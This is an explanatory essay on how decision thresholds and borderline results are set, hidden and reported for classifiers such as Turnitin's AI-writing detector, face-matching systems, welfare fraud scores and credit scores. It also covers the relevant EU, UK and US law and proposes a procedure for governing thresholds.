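Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check student essays, by contrast removed numbers that it used to show. Its AI-writing detector uses two thresholds. According to Turnitin's guide, a model gives each sentence a score from 0 to 1, taking the surrounding text into account, and labels the sentence as AI-written if the score is above a threshold, which the guide doesn't give. The document's score is the percentage of its sentences labeled as AI-written, so a score of 60% does not mean a 60% chance that the student used AI.

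The second threshold determines what the teacher sees. At 20% or more, the teacher sees the percentage and the highlighted sentences. From 1% to 19%, the teacher sees only an asterisk. In a 40-sentence essay, seven flagged sentences make 17.5%, so the teacher sees only the asterisk. If one more sentence crosses the sentence threshold, the teacher sees "20%" and eight highlighted sentences.

Seven weeks after launching its AI writing detector, Turnitin (2023) reported a test on 800,000 academic texts written before ChatGPT existed. False positives were more common when the detector found less than 20% AI writing, so the company put an asterisk beside those scores to mark them as less reliable. It had considered hiding them, but educators consistently objected that this would take away information and the chance to use their own judgment. On 16 July 2024, the company began hiding scores below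 20% (Turnitin, *AI writing detection model* release notes).

Hiding the scores makes a teacher less likely to accuse a student who wrote every word but would have scored 12%, because the teacher has no number or passage to quote. But the teacher also can't tell 2% from 19%, or see whether the flagged sentences are in the main argument or in the introduction, where Turnitin had found more false positives in 2023. The asterisk still shows that the detector found something, so a suspicious teacher may remain suspicious with no evidence to check, and the student has nothing specific to answer. Students can't see these reports unless a teacher shares them.

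The 20% line also affects the published error rates. Turnitin aims for a false positive rate below 1%, but it counts only documents that score above 20%, so a human-written essay that gets an asterisk doesn't count as an error. University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* reports that in the company's tests, the detector caught 84.2% of documents with AI writing and wrongly flagged 0.7% of human ones. At those rates, if 100 essays in 1,000 contain AI writing, the detector would make about 84 correct flags and six false ones. If only ten do, it would make about eight correct flags and seven false ones.

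Turnitin's figure for sentences is easy to misread. In 2023 it reported a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%, explaining that about four of every 100 highlighted sentences may be human-written. That explanation describes a positive predictive value of 96%, and the true false positive rate could be much lower or higher than 4%. Over half of the wrongly highlighted sentences were right next to AI writing, so a student who pastes in one AI paragraph may appear to have pasted in more.

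### What independent tests found

Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports that when Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University ran 81 essays through the detector, it flagged none of those written entirely by people. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to give a precise false positive rate. Even zero false positives in 81 human-written essays would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, and this test had fewer than 81 because many of the essays contained AI text.

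The percentages were much less reliable. When AI had written 15–40% of an essay, the score was often too high, and when AI had written 70–100%, it was consistently too low. The overstatement matters most near the 20% line, where a student who used AI for 15% of an essay might get a percentage and a page of highlighted sentences instead of the asterisk they should get.

Hybrid texts were also the hardest to classify in a test by Hadra et al., who used the detectors' percentages to sort 192 texts into human, hybrid and AI-written. Turnitin classified 61% of all the texts correctly, but only 31% of the hybrids. Originality, a rival detector, classified 69% of all the texts correctly, but only 2% of the hybrids.

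Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, told Times Higher Education that the company accepts missing some AI writing to avoid unfounded accusations. He added that real submissions might give different results from a small set of artificially mixed documents. That is fair. Atamhenwan's results support the claim that wholly human essays rarely score above 20%, but they give much less support to treating 30% as meaningfully different from 20%.

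*AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, cites a study that found no false positives among 160 genuine student assignments, but warns that the rate varies widely with the tool, the sample and the settings, and is highest for students who learned English later. Some universities have stopped using the AI detection feature, including Waterloo in September 2025 and Curtin in January 2026, according to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026).

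A report on an individual essay also needs a date and detector version, because the detector keeps changing. Turnitin updated its English model in October 2025, February 2026 and October 2026, and old reports keep their old scores. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned staff that a draft submitted before the first of these updates and a final version submitted after it might get different scores. A teacher could mistake the difference for a change in how the student worked. When the research group Epoch AI tested AI detectors, it specified the versions available in June 2026, because companies can update them without notice.

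Turnitin could replace the asterisk with a sentence such as "The detector flagged fewer than one sentence in five, a result too unreliable to use as evidence". This would protect the student equally well, and teachers would not have to look up what the asterisk means.

### What should the affected person receive?

A person who receives only a label such as "high risk" can't tell how close the decision was, which matters when deciding whether to contest it. If the threshold is 50, correcting one wrong figure could change the result for an applicant who scored 51, but probably not for one who scored 95.

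A notice should therefore state when a case was borderline and list the main facts the classifier used, so that the person can spot mistakes. It should explain what will happen in the meantime and give a person or office to contact, a deadline, and the kind of evidence that would help. It should also state whether the reviewer will have seen the original label, since that could sway the review. The next section covers which of these the law requires.

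Telling people their case was close will probably encourage appeals, but these are the appeals most likely to change a decision, and an agency can plan for them. If 5% of its 10,000 decisions are borderline and one in five of the people affected appeals, it will have 100 extra reviews to do.

People just below a threshold may need a notice too. Suppose a hospital investigates patients whose cancer risk is 6% or more, and a woman with a 5% risk hears her result was negative. She may ignore symptoms that appear a few months later. Telling her the result was close could frighten her, so the notice should focus on practical advice, such as which symptoms to watch for and when to have another scan.

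### How open cases distort accuracy

Indeterminate results make published accuracy figures hard to interpret. Suppose a classifier assesses 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a condition. It classifies 800 of them, 40 incorrectly, and returns an indeterminate result for the other 200.

| | Flagged | Left open | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Does not have the condition | 35 | 150 | 715 |

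The classifier's accuracy depends on what the researchers do with the middle column.

| Treatment of the open cases | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Count them as failures | 76% | 45% | 79% |
| Count them as positive | 81% | 95% | 79% |
| Count them as negative | 91% | 45% | 96% |

All four rows can be appropriate. If everyone with an open result has a further test, it makes sense to count those results as positive. If a busy clinic sends these people home, their results are in effect negative, and the sensitivity is 45%. Leaving out the open cases measures only the decisions the classifier made, which makes a classifier look better if it avoids difficult ones.

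The simplest solution is to print the first table, from which readers can calculate whichever figure they need. They can also see that 25% of people with open results have the condition, compared with 10% of everybody, so an open result is some evidence of the condition.

How a study counts borderline ratings can greatly change its results. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked five medical educators to judge whether people or AI had written the introductions to journal articles. The educators could also choose one of three mixed categories. They gave 12 of the 30 wholly human introductions a mixed rating and called 13 of the other 18 AI-written. The false positive rate is 72% if the mixed ratings are excluded, 43% if they count as correct and 83% if they count as errors. Cheng and colleagues published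 all three figures, though each is rough because the sample is small.

Reporting borderline results as positives can greatly increase false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a test of two detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays written before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labelled these essays as AI-written. But when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels as AI use and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate for essays rose about tenfold.

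A study should count borderline results by the same rule for AI and human text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes a test of a commercial detector in which any label except "fully human" counted as a flag. An in-between label was therefore a success if AI had rewritten the abstract and an error if a person had written it. A vendor could make its product look much better by counting "mixed" as a success on AI-rewritten abstracts and ignoring it on human-written ones.

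### Is "inconclusive" an error?

This dispute is sharper among firearms examiners, because their error rates may influence whether a jury convicts. They compare marks on cartridge cases to determine whether the same gun fired them, and may answer "identification", "elimination" or "inconclusive". In a 2014 study by Baldwin and colleagues, 218 US examiners made 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. They wrongly reported an identification in 22, correctly reported an elimination in 1,421 and called the other 735 inconclusive.

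Their false positive rate was 1.0% if inconclusive answers are counted as non-errors, and 1.5% if they are excluded. If every inconclusive answer counts as an error, the error rate is 35%. In 2016 the US president's council of science advisers used the 1.5% figure, arguing that it better reflects how often a definite answer is wrong.

Critics say that an examiner who calls clear evidence inconclusive has made a mistake, and that if such answers never counted as errors, examiners could get a perfect score on a test by answering "inconclusive" every time. Defenders reply that some marks on cartridge cases are too poor to interpret, so "inconclusive" is the right answer for them. Both can be true, but telling the two situations apart requires an independent judgment of whether each pair of cartridge cases contained enough information to reach a conclusion.

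When the same gun had fired both cartridge cases in the study, only 11 of 1,090 answers were inconclusive. An inconclusive answer was therefore about 33 times as common when the guns were different. This may be partly because some laboratories don't let examiners report an elimination if the guns are of the same type. A defendant would still want the jury to know that "inconclusive" usually meant a different gun in this test. A laboratory that reports an inconclusive result as neutral, or leaves it out, is withholding evidence that favours the defence.

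### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Medical journals use the 2015 STARD checklist to make studies of diagnostic tests easier to judge. Under the checklist, researchers should state their thresholds, explain them and say whether they chose them before seeing the results. They should also explain how they handled indeterminate results. STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends the checklist with items about the data, the AI system and its testing, and fairness.

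Under TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 reporting guideline for prediction models, researchers should state whether their model gives a probability or a category and, if it gives a category, how and why they chose the thresholds. The guideline has no separate item on indeterminate results, which leaves a gap for systems that abstain. The item is probably missing because most prediction models give a number for every person.

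These checklists help readers who look for excluded results, but a study can follow them and still mislead a hurried reader. The researchers in the invented example could state in their methods section that they excluded 200 indeterminate results, yet put "95% accurate" in the title.

Many studies don't even report thresholds. In a 2020 review, Verbakel and colleagues found that 52 of 86 prediction studies showed an ROC curve without marking any thresholds. A reader could see from such a curve that 90% sensitivity is possible at 80% specificity, but not which cutoff score a hospital would need to achieve it. The reviewers recommend plotting sensitivity and specificity against the threshold instead.

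Results can also be reported in a table. Wynants and colleagues report their ovarian tumour results at eight thresholds with 95% confidence intervals, so a doctor who judges the harms differently can read the row for another threshold.

### Figures for the public

Members of the public can't inspect individual files, so they depend on totals. An organisation that publishes an accuracy figure should also publish its coverage, the number of borderline cases and what happened to them. The British face-matching dispute showed that the share of searches that return a candidate means little without knowing how many of those candidates were the right person.

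A university that uses Turnitin already has some of these figures, since its administrators can see how many reports had an asterisk. Each year it could publish that number, along with how many essays scored 20% or more, how many of those led to a misconduct case and how many cases it upheld. It should report any change to the detector alongside these figures, so that readers don't mistake the effect of that change for a change in students' honesty.

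Secrecy is sometimes reasonable. Turnitin won't name the paraphrasing tools it can detect, because students could then switch to others. Publishing an exact threshold may also help people cheat if they can test their work against it repeatedly. Error rates and counts of borderline cases are much less useful for cheating, so the argument for hiding them is weaker.

### A sample report

The following report is for an invented benefits office that uses a classifier to find possible overpayments. The office keeps the full record on file and gives caseworkers the score only after they have formed a view of the claim.

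| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and software | Claim 4471, assessed 3 March 2026 with version 3.2 |
| Score | 22% estimated chance of an overpayment |
| Uncertainty | 17% to 27%, the middle 90% of scores from 50 retrained models |
| Threshold | 20%, unchanged since January 2025 |
| Reason for the threshold | The office considers a missed overpayment four times as bad as an unnecessary investigation |
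| Distance from the threshold | 2 percentage points above; 13 of the 50 models put the claim below it |
| Result | Borderline, within the review band of 15% to 30% |
| Action | A caseworker checked the file, could not account for income in January and asked for a payslip; payments continue |

The office tests its thresholds on a random audit of 4,000 claims, 400 of which it had overpaid. Total harm in the next table is four units for each missed overpayment and one for each unnecessary investigation.

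| Threshold | Claims flagged | Overpayments found | Overpayments missed | Unnecessary investigations | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,000 | 317 | 83 | 683 | 1,015 |
| 20% | 700 | 265 | 135 | 435 | 975 |
| 25% | 500 | 220 | 180 | 280 | 1,000 |

The threshold of 20% does the least harm, but only just, and somebody who cares more about unnecessary investigations could reasonably argue for 25%.

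The public version leaves out the individual claim and adds what happened to all the claims in the review band. Of 20,000 claims last year, 3,250 fell in the band. Caseworkers closed 2,210 of these after checking the file and investigated another 1,000, finding overpayments in 560. The remaining 40 claims were still open at the end of the year. The office then re-examined a random 200 of the closed claims and found overpayments in 11, which suggests that caseworkers missed about 120 in total.

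The claimant receives a letter:

> We use software to look for claims we may have overpaid. It estimated a 22% chance that we have paid you too much. We check claims at 20% or above, so yours was borderline, and a small correction to your details could change the result. This does not mean you have done anything wrong. A caseworker could not account for £310 of income in January. Please send us your January payslip by 31 March. We will keep paying you while we check. The details we used are on the next page. If any are wrong, or if you disagree with this check, call the review team or write to them at the address above. Someone who has not seen the score or the first caseworker's notes will look at your claim and reply within 14 days.

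## Who must set, disclose and answer for a threshold?

The benefits office in the sample report recorded a reason for its threshold, told the claimant about it and published the results, though few laws would have required it to do any of this.

Some laws fix a threshold. In England and Wales, the drink-driving limit has long been 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, and police normally don't charge anyone with a reading below 40, to allow for error. Parliament could set that number in law because a microgram means the same on every machine. A face-matching score of 0.64 can mean different things in two products, and an update can change what it means in either. Most lawmakers have therefore required safeguards such as tests, explanations and human review, and have left the threshold to whoever runs the system.

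### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such decisions with the person's explicit consent, where a contract requires them, or under a specific law. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

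In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This rejected an argument that companies that only calculate scores had used, that they decided nothing. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and a person who was refused a loan after the bank received a poor score from SCHUFA. Without the ruling, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score to the applicant, even though SCHUFA could explain it and the bank couldn't.

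The ruling makes the agency answerable for a refusal even though the bank chose the threshold, but it doesn't limit where a bank may set that threshold. It may also give applicants to the same bank different rights. Suppose a bank refuses everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is below 90%, accepts everyone above 95%, and has staff assess the rest. The score determines the refusals below 90%, so Article 22 probably covers them. If staff really weigh other evidence when they assess the remaining applicants, Article 22 may not apply to those applicants.

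In February 2025 the Court considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the assessment had actually used her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. For a borderline applicant, this comes close to disclosing the threshold. An applicant who learns that another €50 of monthly income would have been enough knows how near she was without seeing a score.

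### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit, welfare and policing. After a postponement agreed in 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Developers will have to test such systems against "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance. This probably refers to pass marks for the test, such as a sensitivity of at least 90%, rather than the score that triggers a decision. Developers must also document their main design choices for regulators and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Organisations that use the system must follow those instructions, so an organisation that sets the threshold to 0.70 when the instructions specify 0.80 is breaking the rules. If the instructions leave the setting open, the organisation has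 much more freedom. Public bodies and lenders must still assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and a serious assessment would have to cover the threshold.

People must also be able to oversee a high-risk system and override it. Anyone seriously affected by a decision based on such a system can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of this requires the organisation to reveal how close the case was to the threshold.

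The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border agencies where the requirement would be disproportionate. Live face recognition by police in public is largely prohibited (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*), so the check will matter most for searches of stored images.

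The Act's requirement that the two checkers work separately matters because a second check helps less when both make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If half of each checker's mistakes involve lookalikes that would fool anybody, both will confirm about 11%. The rule also loses some true matches. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of those, the pair will reject up to 19%. The Act doesn't prevent an agency from lowering its threshold, which would give both checkers more lookalikes to rule out.

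### Who sets a police threshold in Britain?

The UK replaced its own version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If the decision is significant, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The test applies to each individual decision, so an engineer who sets one threshold for everybody uses human judgment but is presumably not involved in any one person's case. A caseworker who approves 60 flags an hour is involved in each case, but a court might doubt that spending a minute on it is meaningful involvement.

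In policing, an officer normally decides what to do about a face match, so this test rarely has any effect. National guidance leaves the threshold to each force. Under the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), the senior responsible officer for a live system decides how many false alerts are acceptable. The guidance's suggested limit is one false alert per 1,000 people who pass the cameras. On a day when 35,000 people pass, as in the Oxford Street test, that would allow 35 false alerts, about six times as many as the laboratory's results imply for Corsight's software at a threshold of 55.

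Forces have used this freedom differently. South Wales Police use a threshold of 0.64 and allow a lower one only if the application gives "a full rationale", according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The same article quotes Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, as saying that police in England and Wales are "really just marking their own homework".

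Equality law gives the public some protection. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached their equality duty by not doing enough to find out whether their live system was biased by race or sex. The vendor had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the judges held that this didn't excuse the force. They did not prescribe a threshold, but the laboratory's later tests found bias at some thresholds and not at others, so a force that tests one threshold and then uses another would have trouble defending itself.

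Data protection law also requires police to take appropriate steps to identify and eliminate bias, according to the ICO's *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026). The ICO can order an organisation to correct a breach and can fine it. It has audited five forces, beginning with South Wales and Gwent. When it published that first audit, the ICO (2025) warned that the result did not "give the green light to all police forces".

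Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* that the auditors made 107 recommendations across the five forces. The forces accepted all of them, at least partially. The weaknesses included unclear senior oversight, poor records and too little checking of accuracy and bias. Muncaster reports that compliance was better for live systems than for searches of stored photographs, for which police chiefs had reversed a stricter threshold in 2024.

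The audits have put pressure on forces, but forces still choose their own thresholds. The ICO's *Essex Police* (2026) notes that the force consented to its audit. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports the force's statement that it had already stopped its live deployments because of early findings about bias. Essex had commissioned its own studies and paused voluntarily, and a force without such studies might have continued its deployments.

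### Would the planned British law change this?

In November 2026 the government announced a statute for police and other public bodies that use biometrics. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises an independent oversight body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that developers or forces must have the technology independently tested for bias by age, gender and race. In extreme cases, the oversight body could seek an injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

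That announcement does not give anyone the job of setting or approving a match threshold. The watchdog would advise on standards, and the government would consult it when writing a code of practice. The code could include a threshold rule, such as a maximum false alert rate or a ban on lowering a threshold without approval. But the ICO points out that codes of practice are not usually directly enforceable, and that regulators instead enforce the legislation behind them. A threshold rule might therefore have little force unless the statute refers to it.

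In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, which preceded the plan, the Home Office proposed sharing "the burden of threshold setting" between Parliament, ministers, oversight bodies and police. In context, this means deciding when an intrusion on privacy is justified, not setting a cut-off for match scores. The Home Office also asked whether the new body should set standards for scientific validity and issue compliance notices. Either power could be used to control match-score thresholds.

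William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras in England and Wales, supports the plan but thinks it lacks detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will judge whether each use of the technology is effective and acceptable, and how national technical standards will emerge. As of mid-November, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament. The Home Affairs Committee, a group of MPs, has since opened an inquiry into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026) and could press ministers on both questions.

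Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter model in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*. High-risk uses would need permission from an independent regulator and technology certified in advance, and using the technology outside the rules would be an offence. If each certificate covered the software at a stated threshold, a police force would need a new certificate before lowering the threshold.

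Police could object that this is too slow when a child is missing. Under existing guidance, a superintendent must normally authorise a live deployment, but in an emergency an inspector can do so, and a superintendent then decides whether it continues. An emergency change of threshold could work the same way. A regulator that approved error rates instead of scores would also avoid rewriting its rule each time a vendor changed its scale.

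### Credit, medical devices and state laws in the US

US credit law requires a lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons. Under the federal rules, it is not enough to say that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score".

The official commentary describes a way to find the reasons by comparing a refused applicant with people who only just passed. If a lender's minimum score is 620, it can take the applicants who scored 620 or slightly more and calculate their average points for each factor. If they averaged 55 points for existing debts and the refused applicant got 30, debt is probably the first reason to give. When the score came from a credit bureau, the lender must also disclose the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors behind it, but it need not disclose the minimum. An applicant can therefore learn that she scored 618 on a scale from 300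 to 850 without learning that 620 would have been enough.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to regulating the threshold itself. If a medical device labels scans positive or negative, its sensitivity and specificity depend on a threshold, so the FDA in effect reviews that threshold along with the test results. The maker normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

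Since 2022, makers have also been able to get some changes approved in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes each change, how the maker will test it and what could go wrong. A maker of breast-screening software, for example, might propose to reset its threshold after a scanner upgrade like the Scottish one, as long as sensitivity stays within one percentage point on a fixed set of confirmed cancers. The FDA's detailed guidance on these plans is only advice, but a maker must follow its plan once the agency has authorised it. The FDA regulates makers, not hospitals, so it doesn't approve the threshold a hospital picks when the product allows a choice.

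State laws mostly cover notice, explanation and appeal. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by California's privacy rules must tell people before using automated technology to make significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs. They must also explain a decision on request and often let people opt out. The rules don't apply if the decision involves a person who understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower one that also starts in January 2027. Neither state tells businesses where to set a threshold.

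New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to have a yearly bias audit, but the audit may not test the threshold an employer uses. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares how often members of each group score above the median. But an employer may interview only the top 10%. Two groups could be equally likely to score above the median while one was three times as likely to get an interview.

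### A procedure for choosing and changing a threshold

An organisation that waits for the law to tell it how to manage a threshold will mostly wait in vain. The rules and evidence so far suggest seven steps:

1. Name an owner. One senior person chooses the threshold and answers for it, with advice from the vendor and the data team.
2. Record the reason, together with the false positives and misses that the owner accepts.
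3. Test neighbouring thresholds, and show the results for each group of people.
4. Require somebody outside the team to sign off any change.
5. Log borderline cases and overrides, including what reviewers knew when they decided.
6. Recheck the threshold after any update to the classifier or the equipment that supplies its data.
7. Publish the results and the history of changes.

A written reason for a threshold can be short. Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document* gives test results for its live system at thresholds of 0.60 and 0.64. At 0.60, the system found older people more reliably than younger ones. At 0.64 or higher, the test produced no false positives for any group, and the agency adopted 0.64 for its trial. Readers can dispute that choice because the document includes the evidence.

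Testing by group can matter even when the overall figures hardly differ. The invented benefits office found that thresholds of 15%, 20% and 25% did almost equal harm in its audit of 4,000 claims. Suppose 1,000 of those claims came from people with irregular earnings, and the office had overpaid 150 of those people. For each group, the middle columns show the share of correctly paid claimants the office would investigate.

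| Threshold | Irregular earners | Everyone else | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 35% | 14% | 1,015 |
| 20% | 25% | 8% | 975 |
| 25% | 16% | 5% | 1,000 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 25% would increase total harm by less than 3% but spare about one in 11 correctly paid irregular earners an investigation. The owner could reasonably choose either threshold, but should see this table first.

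A request to change a threshold should state how many people's labels would change and estimate, from a sample, how many of those labels were right. The British forces that complained in 2024 reported how many leads they had lost, apparently without knowing how many of them were good. The person who approves the change should not be someone whose workload or results would improve because of it.

The steps differ in how much law and evidence there is behind them.

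| Step | Legal force | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name an owner | Mostly advice, as in British police guidance | ICO auditors found unclear oversight, but no test of the remedy |
| Record the reason | AI Act documentation duties for developers from December 2027 | Little; mainly makes later checks possible |
| Test by group | Equality duty for British public bodies; AI Act for some accuracy figures | Strong: bias in face matching varied greatly with the threshold |
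| Sign off changes | FDA permission for significant device changes; elsewhere mostly local policy | The 2024 reversal, a single case |
| Log borderline cases and overrides | AI Act requires automatic logs, but no separate count of borderline cases | Indirect: sampling near a threshold finds misses efficiently |
| Recheck after updates | FDA rules for devices; US credit rules for some scoring systems | Strong: a scanner upgrade roughly tripled recalls |
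| Publish | Few duties to publish the threshold itself | Little on whether publication improves decisions |

"Strong" here means that the evidence shows a real problem that the step would detect. Nobody seems to have compared organisations that follow the whole procedure with organisations that don't. The quickest steps, naming an owner and writing down a reason, have some of the weakest evidence. But they would take an afternoon, so it makes little sense to wait for a trial. Logging needs more thought, because a record of every borderline case is also a list of people who were nearly classified as fraudsters or suspects. The organisation should restrict who can see it and delete it after the audit.

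### The case for secrecy

The main argument against publishing a threshold is that people will game it. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and the figure is public. Some customers split large deposits into smaller ones to avoid a report, so Congress made doing so a crime. A welfare office that published its threshold and the weight of each factor could show fraudsters which details to change.

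But knowing the threshold is little help to someone who can't see their score or control what goes into it. A wanted man who learns that the police use 0.64 still doesn't know what he would score, and a mask would help him at any threshold. The Metropolitan Police, South Wales Police, Essex Police and Immigration Enforcement have all disclosed the thresholds of their live systems. The Home Office refused to reveal the threshold for searching stored photographs, though disclosing it seems no more dangerous.

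Changing one's score is sometimes legitimate. A borrower who pays off a credit card to reach a lender's minimum has become a safer borrower. The danger of gaming is greatest when a person can change an input without changing the real risk, and can try repeatedly until the label changes. An office can limit the number of attempts. It can also check a small random share of cases below the threshold, so that no score guarantees avoiding a check. Those checks would also find cases the classifier missed.

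Another objection, and a fair one, is that the public will misunderstand the number. Biometric Update, a specialist publication, compared Essex's threshold of 55 with the 0.64 used by other forces and asked about the impact of "a lower similarity threshold", although the two products use different scales. Publishing error rates beside the threshold would address this. If only one can be public, the error rates are more useful.

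Companies also claim thresholds and scoring methods as trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company objecting to disclosure must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. California, by contrast, lets businesses leave out trade secrets and details that would weaken their defences against fraud.

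The European approach seems better suited to thresholds, because the organisation that wants secrecy is often the one whose choice needs checking. The ICO learned of the bias in the police database more than a year after police chiefs had raised and then lowered the threshold. Even a good reason to keep the threshold from the public would not have justified keeping it from the regulator.
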